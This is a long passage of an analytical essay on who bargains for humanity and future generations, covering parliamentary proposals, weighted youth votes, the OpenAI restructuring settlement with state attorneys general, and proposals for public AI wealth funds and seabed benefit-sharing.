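The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that environmentalists elect special members of parliament to represent future generations. These voters could then also vote them out. Ekeli objects that environmentalists would have two votes each while everyone else had one. Dobson suggests that they could give up their ordinary vote, but this does not explain why environmentalists should be the ones to choose representatives for future generations. Other people care about their descendants too, and may know more about pensions or debt. If the special members held 5 or 10% of the seats, they could argue and trade votes, but they would lose whenever the other parties agreed on a short-sighted policy.

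Ekeli would instead give new powers to ordinary members of parliament. Any third of them could delay a bill until after the next election if they believed it would seriously harm future generations. They could also demand a referendum, held one to two years later so that people had time to study the question. They would first have to present a plausible case that the bill was harmful. The bill's supporters would then have to rebut that case, and a constitutional court would settle disputes.

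One democratic objection is that a minority could obstruct what most representatives want. Ekeli answers that the minority could only delay the decision, which a majority would still make in the end, and that a majority has a better claim to obedience if it has considered everyone its decision affects. Elected members of every party hold this power and might need it themselves one day, so it has more defenders than Shoham's, which belonged to a single official.

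Ekeli admits that members might use the power to delay bills for other ends. A third of parliament could hold up a carbon tax by arguing that slower growth would leave posterity poorer. The court could reject a request made in bad faith, but economists disagree about such forecasts, so judges would often have to decide which one was plausible. A greater weakness is that the minority has no bill to delay when a government harms later people by doing nothing, such as when it never introduces a climate policy.

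### More votes for the young

Mulkeen made a more radical proposal in a 2025 article, which she explains in *Intergenerational fairness*, an interview with the EESC, an advisory body of the European Union. An independent commission of experts and youth representatives would look for laws and policies that might do serious and lasting harm. If it found one, such as a plan for major new oil extraction, it could call a referendum in which everyone could vote but younger people's votes would count for more. Her reason is that older people in ageing societies outnumber the young and vote more often, although the young will live with the results for longer.

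Suppose 30 of every 100 voters are under 35, and 70% of them oppose a new oilfield, as do 40% of the older voters. The opponents then have 21 + 28 = 49 of the 100 votes, and the oilfield goes ahead. If the younger voters' votes count double, the opponents have 42 + 28 = 70 of 130 votes, or 54%, and they block the oilfield.

Critics will say that this abandons the principle of one person, one vote. A defender can reply that everyone is young once, so each person would have the extra weight for part of their life. This is reasonable for people who grow up under the system, but not for someone who is 70 when it begins and loses influence without ever having had the advantage. *Too old to vote?* (Poama and Volacu, 2023) considers the more extreme idea of taking the vote away from older citizens altogether. It examines the arguments that the old have too much influence on election day and that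 they have too much influence as seen from the future, and finds both hard to apply.

In *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy*, Klemperer proposes making voting compulsory instead. This would correct for young people's lower turnout while keeping every vote equal. But old people would still outnumber young ones, and compulsory voting would not help Mulkeen's side in the example if the young already voted as often as everyone else.

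The commission raises a separate democratic worry because it would decide which questions go to a weighted vote. When a vote is close, that choice could in effect decide the result. Governments would therefore have a strong reason to try to control who sits on the commission, and if ministers appointed its members, they could choose people who would rarely find a problem. Mulkeen would limit weighted votes to exceptional cases where harm would be hard to reverse, which reduces the danger, but someone would still have to decide which cases are exceptional.

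Young voters are also imperfect stand-ins for people who do not exist yet. Someone who is 20 today has good reason to worry about the climate in 2070, but much less reason of their own to worry about 2200. They could use a double vote to support a loan that falls due after their death.

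## The OpenAI restructuring and who negotiated for humanity

In 2024 and 2025, two American state officials negotiated with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on behalf of everyone in the world. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so its leaders had to deal with the officials who supervise charities when they wanted to turn it into something closer to an ordinary company.

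The mission statements of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, quoted in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), all speak of benefiting humanity. But Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company and Anthropic was never a charity, so no official could demand terms for humanity when either of them changed its plans. OpenAI had taken on a charity's legal duties, which were an obstacle for its investors. Humanity therefore had something the company wanted, as future asbestos victims did when manufacturers tried to buy their right to sue.

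### Why humanity cannot sue

If a woman leaves $1 million in trust for her two nieces, either niece can sue a dishonest trustee. If she leaves it to relieve poverty in Ohio, a poor person there usually cannot sue, because no particular person is entitled to any of the money. Under charity law, the beneficiaries have to be this loosely defined, since a trust for a few named people is not a charity. Charities can also last forever, so their beneficiaries can include people who do not exist yet.

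In the United States, stopping trustees from keeping a charity's money is mainly the job of each state's attorney general. A charity's own directors can sue too, and so can a few people with a special interest in it. Most beneficiaries can't, because lawsuits from all of them might use up the charity's money, especially if it serves eight billion people. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings held that post in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

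### A year of negotiations

In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and the nonprofit was to receive any profits above the caps. In autumn 2024, news emerged that OpenAI planned to free the business from the nonprofit's control. Jennings opened a review on 9 October. By January 2025, Bonta was asking how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

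Outside groups also objected. In April, dozens of Californian nonprofits petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets, and a group that included former OpenAI employees and law professors published an open letter against the plan. They had no right to bargain with OpenAI, but they could give the officials arguments and make it embarrassing for them to do nothing. Early in May, OpenAI gave way on the main point and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. But ten days later OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that many of the legal claims in one petition "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

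Under the new plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the limits on investors' returns would end. Critics kept pressing the officials, for example in CalMatters' *Why California’s attorney general must continue the investigation into OpenAI* (2025). The officials negotiated for another five months, and Jennings hired an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the finances. OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October 2025. The next day Delaware announced that it would not object either, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

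Unlike the lawyers for the asbestos class in *Amchem*, who could only settle, Jennings and Bonta could go to court. This was a serious threat, because a lawsuit might have held up the restructuring for years, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had made billions of dollars of its investment conditional on a restructuring by the end of 2025. But nearly all the charity's wealth was its interest in the business, so a legal battle that crippled OpenAI would also have impoverished the charity.

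### What OpenAI agreed to

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft got roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It will receive additional shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. The higher the price is above that threshold, the more shares it will receive.

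Microsoft could bargain for itself. Besides its shares, it secured access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, though it is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier (Fortune, 2025).

The foundation kept a special class of shares that lets it appoint and dismiss all the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board.

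In its agreement with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice (2025) also secured regular meetings with the foundation's directors and the company's senior staff, and an annual public report on progress towards the mission. The foundation must give the state at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's mission or a change of control, and must pay for any experts the state hires to examine the proposal.

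Directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but they may weigh it against shareholders' profits when they decide what to charge, which countries to serve or how widely to share the gains from AI.

### Whether 26% is a fair share

There is no market price for humanity's share of an AI company, so the obvious benchmark is what the charity had before, which was control of the business and a claim to profits above the caps on investors' returns. The charity kept control, at least formally, so the financial question is whether a 26% stake and a warrant make up for the profits it gave up.

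Suppose the limits had allowed investors and staff to take the first $1 trillion and left everything above that to the charity. (The real limits varied from one investor to another.)

| What the company turns out to be worth | Charity's part under the old limits | 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

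The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse if it does extremely well. If the company were to end up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion, the 26% stake would be worth more on average than the old arrangement as long as the chance of the higher figure was below about 2%. OpenAI's leaders expect AI to transform the whole economy, and the more likely that is, the more the charity seems to have given away. People might also need a share most if one company became worth $10 trillion, because many could have lost their jobs to AI.

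The table leaves out the warrant, which would return some of the gain in the best outcome. It also assumes that the company would have grown just as large with the limits in place. Investors might have put in much less money if they could not keep the largest gains, and a 26% stake in a large company can be worth more than most of the value of a small one.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi thinks the charity had held most of the claims to future profit in a company worth well over $500 billion. He compares the deal to talking a mugger down from all your money to half of it. The comparison is unfair to the investors, who had supplied billions of dollars that the charity could not have raised, but it shows a weakness in how people often defend the settlement. They point out that the final terms are much better than OpenAI's first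 plan, which would have left the charity without control. That doesn't show the terms are fair, any more than a surgeon shows that $50,000 is a fair price by first demanding $90,000.

An outside bid gives a rough check on whether the foundation's 26% share was fair. In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled, and OpenAI's board refused. The offer was 62% of OpenAI's last valuation by investors, $157 billion, but only 32% of the $300 billion at which they valued it seven weeks later. The offer was also for control, which the foundation has kept. Musk ran a rival company and was suing OpenAI, so he had reasons to name a price that would make trouble. The bid suggests that 26% was not absurdly low, but it doesn't establish that the share was fair.

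The officials may have had better evidence. Jennings had Moelis's advice, but her announcement puts no value on what the charity gave up. The California agreement describes the deal as "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and relies on information from OpenAI and its advisers. If the states published the valuations, people could see how they accounted for the possibility that OpenAI becomes very successful. The officials have not shown the people they represent that the charity was paid enough, though critics cannot prove it was underpaid without the valuations.

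The limits protected humanity's claim to the largest gains, and the restructuring transferred much of that claim to investors. If an independent negotiator would have insisted on a better price for that claim, investors gained from humanity's inability to bargain, and it would be fair to call that exploitation.

### The same people on both boards

Those who think the charity lost control point to the overlap between the two boards. The foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but in October 2025 seven of its eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, who called the foundation's control "illusory" because nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

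In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The board's legal right to dismiss the company's leaders is of limited use if staff and investors can make it too damaging to exercise.

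Both states required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment that critics published a year after the settlement, notes that he was appointed about six weeks before the deadline and after an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. It acknowledges that the appointment met the minimum requirement.

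But the California agreement refers to a "current" director who would serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI brought in a newcomer, Christiano, instead of asking an existing director to give up a seat at the company. The foundation's board had grown to 11, so nine of its directors sat on both boards. Christiano's expertise may matter more than the numbers, because a safety committee has to understand what it is asked to approve. Still, the other nine could easily outvote him and Kolter on anything the whole board decides.

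The foundation's shareholding in OpenAI creates a further conflict of interest. If halting a dangerous model cut OpenAI's share price by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion that it could have spent on medical research. OpenAI presents the shareholding as a way to align incentives, and it does give the foundation a reason to want the company to succeed. But it also gives the foundation, whose money is meant to benefit humanity, a reason to oppose delays.

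### Musk's lawsuit

Musk co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor. He sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion, arguing among other things that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that an advisory jury found in May that he had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. No court therefore decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. To get a ruling on that question, Musk would first have to overturn the finding about the deadline on appeal.

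Deadlines for lawsuits are reasonable when the person suing knew about the problem and waited. They make less sense for a charity's beneficiaries, since a child born in 2030 can't be blamed for failing to sue in time. Musk was an odd person to represent those beneficiaries, because a defeat for OpenAI would have helped his AI company. A public official with no rival business is a better representative, even if Musk was right about the law.

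The attorneys general can still act. California's agreement waives none of the state's rights and depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told the state, so Bonta or a successor could return to court if OpenAI had left out something important. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general was separately investigating OpenAI's treatment of users' safety, data and children. That inquiry protects people who use OpenAI's products, but the charity's beneficiaries also include people who will never use them.

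### A very rich charity with little cash

The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it had $140.2 billion of shares and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, which made it the largest charity in the United States. These figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) describes. The $167 billion total is about $21 for each person on Earth.

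*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced in October 2025 that the OpenAI Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to protection against the risks of AI, but set no deadline. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. In eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars of this, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, but at that rate it would have to spend over $8 billion a year.

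One good reason for the delay is that shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June 2026, when investors valued it at $852 billion. In September Altman postponed the offering until 2027, calling this an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December OpenAI was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it had hoped.

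A listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares to fund grants. It would also bring in many more shareholders who want profits and have legal means to defend their interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with enough shares can sue to enforce even the company's duty to pursue its public purpose. The public that the company is meant to benefit has to rely on the foundation and the attorneys general.

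### Two states and eight billion people

Nobody outside California and Delaware could vote for Bonta or Jennings. The two states have about 40 million inhabitants, or half a per cent of humanity. Bonta signed his agreement on behalf of the people of California, and it requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters there, subject to its directors' other duties. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this requirement among his achievements. Keeping the headquarters in California provides jobs and tax revenue for Californians but does nothing for a farmer in Malawi. If Bonta gave up anything to get this requirement, humanity lost something for the benefit of his voters.

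Delaware has an interest of its own, because it earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there and might go elsewhere if its officials were too strict. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons welcomed the deal as good for the state's standing in corporate governance. It also praised a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests", although the charity's legal purpose is to benefit everyone.

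OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 organisations, all of them in the United States. That is a small sum for this foundation, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease could help people everywhere, but patients in poor countries would benefit only if they could afford it. A negotiator for them might have asked for cheap access to medicines and AI models, which neither state's published terms include. The foundation also chooses what to fund, and people have no individual claim on it, though they might have one on the public wealth fund that OpenAI has since proposed.

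The interests of Californians and everyone else are much closer on safety. If the safety committee stops the release of a model that could kill everyone, it protects people in Malawi as well as San Francisco. Officials can therefore represent the world more convincingly when they demand a power to halt models than when they divide $130 billion. The safety conditions would also have been the hardest part of the settlement for anyone else to obtain. The outside groups could not sign an agreement with OpenAI, Musk's case failed, and no international body had any authority over the company's structure. Bonta and Jennings had that authority, and they used it to preserve a veto that OpenAI's first plan would have put at risk.

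None of this amounts to consent. The beneficiaries did not vote on the terms, and most probably never heard of the negotiations. The best substitute is the attorneys general's legal duty to the charity's beneficiaries, which covers even a person in Malawi who cannot vote for them. That duty would be a more convincing substitute if the officials had to publish their reasons and invite comments from abroad before accepting a deal of this size.

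People born later will depend on the successors of these officials. The foundation's board may decide at any time to give up the shares that carry control of the company. California would have 21 days to respond, whereas the first review took more than a year. A future attorney general and a future board could also end the agreement by mutual consent. Beneficiaries who thought this was a mistake would usually have no right to challenge it in court.

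## Proposals to give the public a stake in AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation holds its shares for the benefit of humanity, but nobody can demand a payment from it. Politicians and AI companies have proposed benefiting people more directly, through a public fund that would own part of the industry and pay them a regular sum. The proposals differ in who sets the terms, who gets the money and whether the public gains any control over the companies.

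Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made an early proposal, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. An AI company would promise, before it knew how rich it would become, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. They measured profits against the output of the world economy, which is now about $120 trillion a year. In their illustration, a company would give away nothing from the part of its profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company that earned $200 billion a year would owe $800 million, about ten cents for each person alive. One that earned $2.4 trillion would owe about $250 billion, or $31 each.

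A company might promise to share profits that will probably never exist, even though humanity cannot force it to, because the promise costs shareholders little. But the company still writes the terms and can refuse. The closest real example was OpenAI's limits on investors' returns, which ended when the company restructured in 2025.

### Half the shares

On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would require any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI to give the federal government half of its shares. The bill covers makers of large AI models, as well as AI data centres, the chips inside them and advanced robots. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI business.

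The company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and a founder who had owned 20% would then own 10%. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity for all of humanity, would lose half of its 26% stake to a fund for Americans.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but companies would owe more whenever they issued shares. A company that sold 10 million new shares to investors, or gave them to its staff, would have to give the fund another 10 million. That would make raising money more expensive. The sales threshold could also discourage growth. If a company worth $5 billion increased its AI sales from $199 million to $201 million, its owners would lose $2.5 billion.

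A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to the same party. They would serve for five years, could not own shares in AI companies, and could not have worked for one in the previous two years. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one member would represent expertise in AI safety. The bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, and many people with that experience have never worked on safety.

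The government would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes. With half the votes, the government could block anything that needs a majority, and it would usually win because the other shareholders would seldom all vote against it. The commission would also appoint directors to each company's board. These directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

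*'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill had no cosponsors when it appeared. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, still showed it in committee in mid-August. It will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

### Seven trillion dollars

Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would hold about $7 trillion at current valuations, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An annual payout of 5% would be $350 billion.

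| Yearly payout | Total | For each American | For each person alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 | $43 |
| 3% of $7 trillion | $210 billion | $620 | $26 |
| 5% of $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 | $4 |

Sanders would pay only people in the United States. Yet his bill justifies the tax on the grounds that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, music, computer code and conversations, and that the wealth must therefore benefit humanity. Nigerian novelists and Indian programmers contributed to that too. If contributing gives people a claim to the money, it is hard to see why Americans should get $1,030 each and everyone else nothing. Sharing the money worldwide would also do more good. A worldwide share of $43 a year would raise the income of someone who lives on $2 a day by about 6%, whereas $1,030 raises a $60,000 income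 by less than 2%.

The bill also accuses a small number of oligarchs of having "essentially stolen" this work. If that is right, the obvious remedy is to compensate the people whose work the companies took. Some authors were able to sue for compensation, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Most people whose words trained the models have no such case. A public fund could compensate them, but the bill does not explain why their contribution is worth half of every company rather than 5% or 80%.

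Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises a more basic objection, which Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The funds in Alaska and Norway hold money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas private investors paid for the AI companies. This is a good objection to treating the companies as public property. It is weaker against a tax on the risks they impose on everyone else, but Sanders's bill would take the same half from careful companies as from reckless ones.

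The payments are also less certain than the headline figure suggests. The bill would authorise Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year but would not oblige it to. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. On average, large American companies pay annual dividends of about 1% of their market value. At that rate the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $200 for each American. It could raise more by selling shares, but it would lose the votes attached to them. Roll Call reports that the bill would forbid sales, but the bill's text forbids only payments that *require* one.

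### Saving for people not yet born

People born in 2080 would also have a claim to a fund built on humanity's accumulated knowledge, but they cannot object if people alive today spend it first. Alaska and Norway have both tried to limit their own spending from their oil funds.

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature cannot spend. A later law lets legislators draw about 5% of the fund's multi-year average value and divide it between public services and a dividend for every resident. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that residents have no automatic right to it, because legislators must approve the money each year.

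Norway's government puts all of its net income from oil and gas into a fund. Over time, it is supposed to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it has estimated at 3% since 2017. The money pays for public services and is not distributed directly to citizens.

If AI shares also return 3% a year after inflation, a fund that pays out 5% will shrink by about 2% a year. Sanders's annual payout of $350 billion would fall to about $210 billion after 25 years and to $46 billion after a century, in today's money. Norway's rule would pay $210 billion every year. Under that rule, each American would at first get about $410 a year less, but after the first 25 years everyone would get more.

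With returns of 7%, the fund would keep growing even while it paid out 5%, and Norway's rule would make people alive today save for descendants much richer than themselves. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so there is reason to link the payout to the fund's actual returns instead of fixing it at 5%. Norway also spreads its money over thousands of companies in many industries, while Sanders's fund would own only AI companies and could lose most of its value if AI fell short of investors' expectations.

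Alaskans would have to amend their constitution to spend their fund's principal, but an ordinary majority in Congress could change Sanders's rules. None of the seven commissioners would represent later generations.

### Smaller stakes, by agreement

AI companies prefer to give up much less. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every American citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had also been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months. Altman met Sanders in June and told him he agreed with public ownership but could not support a 50% stake.

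In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares. *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who called the talks "very preliminary", and reports that the aim was for other AI companies to give a similar share. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $43 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American $6. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the fund would hold $700 billion and, at the same rate, could pay each American about $100 a year.

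President Trump has welcomed the idea, describing it in June as almost "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). His administration has been buying or negotiating for stakes in companies since 2025, and by December 2026 it held stakes in 41, as CBS News reported in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

The best-documented of these deals, in which the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, was hardly voluntary. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, which record a government lawyer warning Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The government can evidently obtain a stake when it has something to threaten a company with. But the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said in December 2025 that the government's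 stakes were not voting shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hassett Likens US Company Stakes to Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2025). Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that in Intel's case the government also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in profits, so the public exchanged enforceable conditions for shares that gave it no say.

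The US government could next take a stake in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) reported that officials wanted people to take the idea seriously, but that Trump had not proposed it to the company or specified the stake's size or price. Charles's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned against the idea.

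Bessent would rather put AI companies' shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children. The government puts in $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028, according to Accounting Today's *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026). Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump Account changes could take heat next year* that the Treasury moved in the autumn to enrol children automatically and to allow gifts of individual companies' shares. In November, Bessent said that one of Anthropic's founders would soon make a large gift to the accounts, according to Reuters's *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026).

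Children cannot bargain, so a gift may be the most they can expect without a law. But donors choose how much to give, and children depend on adults to claim the gift. More than 90% of the 25 million accounts that the businessman Michael Dell had funded were unclaimed by parents, according to International Business Times UK's *Billionaire Michael Dell Urges US Parents to Claim $250 Trump Accounts* (2026).

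| Proposal | Who sets the terms | Who benefits | Control over the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Each company, in advance | Potentially everyone | None |
| Sanders's bill | Congress | People in the United States | Half the votes, and directors on each board |
| OpenAI's reported 5% stake | The company and the White House | Americans | Undecided |
| Gifts to Trump Accounts | Each donor, within Treasury rules | American children | None |

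### Owners who also regulate

DeHaven also warns that a government that owns part of a company cannot regulate it neutrally. If regulators delayed a dangerous model and AI shares fell by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment to each American would fall by about $100. Voters would notice the smaller payment but might never know what harm the delay had prevented.

Defenders can reply that the government already profits from AI companies by taxing them, but federal corporation tax takes only 21% of profits. If the government also owned half the shares, its portion would be about 60%, so the conflict of interest would be much larger.

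A better reply is that the public would also suffer the harm. Imagine a model that would earn shareholders $100 billion but do $300 billion of expected damage to Americans. Private owners might release it if nobody could make them pay for the damage. A commission with half the shares would weigh the public's $50 billion gain against its $300 billion loss and refuse to release the model.

The reply fails if most of the damage happens abroad. If the $300 billion fell evenly on everyone alive, Americans would bear about $12 billion of it. A commission that cared only about Americans would approve the release, because they would gain $50 billion. Without the shares, it would have much less reason to approve it. National ownership can therefore protect a country's own citizens while making things worse for everyone else.

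A stake could also lead people to accept too much risk from AI. For someone with an income of $60,000, an extra $1,000 a year would justify only about a 0.3% risk of extinction, but people who receive the money may not do that calculation. Alaskans became very attached to the dividend from their state's oil fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending part of the fund's earnings on public services. Keeping that dividend did not require them to accept a danger to their lives, but a politician who wanted to slow AI down could face similar resistance.

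The proposed dividends would at least not take away anyone's legal rights. The asbestos settlements paid people for giving up their right to sue. Americans who received $1,000 from Sanders's fund could still sue an AI company and vote for strict regulation.

The strongest objection to OpenAI's proposal, and to stakes without votes, is that even a generous payment gives people no say over the danger. Sanders's bill largely meets this objection for Americans, because directors who care about safety could oppose a reckless launch from inside the company. Roll Call quotes Sanders as wanting to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

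His commission could struggle to stop a race, however. The bill forbids it to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, so it could press one developer to wait but could not arrange for all of them to wait together. The ban is sensible because a single owner of half the industry might otherwise let prices rise. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, titled its critique of the bill *An End to AI Competition*. Congress could keep the ban for prices and make an exception for safety.

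Votes can also speed up development. A president who wanted this could appoint commissioners who agreed, and they could overrule managers who wanted to slow down.

### The seabed as common heritage

None of these American proposals gives other countries a vote. Governments have tried to negotiate on everyone's behalf in one comparable case, over minerals on the deep ocean floor beyond any country's waters.

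In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, urged governments to reserve this seabed for everyone before a few rich countries divided it up. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea made it the "common heritage of mankind", which no state or company may own. The International Seabed Authority, which has about 170 members, acts for humanity as a whole. It grants contracts to explore for minerals, writes the rules for mining and is supposed to share the proceeds fairly, with particular attention to poorer countries.

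The convention includes a substitute for bargaining. A company that applies to explore must usually describe two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority chooses one to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. Because the company does not know which site it will keep, it has a reason to divide fairly even though it knows more about the minerals. But some of the reserved sites have since gone to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga. The intended beneficiaries could not afford to mine for themselves, so they needed a partner and had to bargain with it from a weak position.

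The members have found it much harder to agree on how much miners should pay. Under one option they discussed, miners would pay 2% of the metal's value in the early years and 6% later. African governments argued that this was far too little. If a mine sold $2 billion of metal a year, 6% would be $120 million, or about 1.5 cents for each person alive. The Authority's finance committee has considered putting the money into a global fund rather than dividing up such small sums. A fund might also leave some of the money for later generations, who cannot mine the same metal again.

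The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under a 1980 American law, including for the international seabed. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no country may license mining there alone, but the Authority's members ended their July 2025 session without agreeing on mining rules. In January 2026, American regulators simplified their process so a company could apply for exploration and commercial mining together.

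The Authority has bargaining power only while companies need its permission. If investors and buyers accept an American licence, the Authority can charge no more than a miner would pay to avoid the legal dispute. The Authority's members can still refuse to buy or process metal mined without its permission, which would make an American licence less valuable.

AI would be harder to manage in this way. Diplomats had time to negotiate over the minerals because the minerals stayed where they were and Pardo raised the issue long before anybody could mine them profitably. AI companies already earn billions and do not need permission from any international body. An authority for AI would have to get its power from the governments that control chips, data centres and large markets, including the United States.

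### Sharing AI between countries

Current proposals for international benefit-sharing mostly avoid ownership. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. Access costs companies the least to give, and it could help a rural clinic more than $43 per patient would. But a company that provides access can withdraw it, and a country that relies on one foreign system becomes easier to pressure.

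In 2025 the UN secretary-general proposed a Global Fund for AI, financed by voluntary contributions, to help poorer countries acquire skills, data and computing power. Its initial target was $1 billion to $3 billion. Even $3 billion is less than 40 cents per person worldwide, and less than 1% of one year's payout from Sanders's fund.

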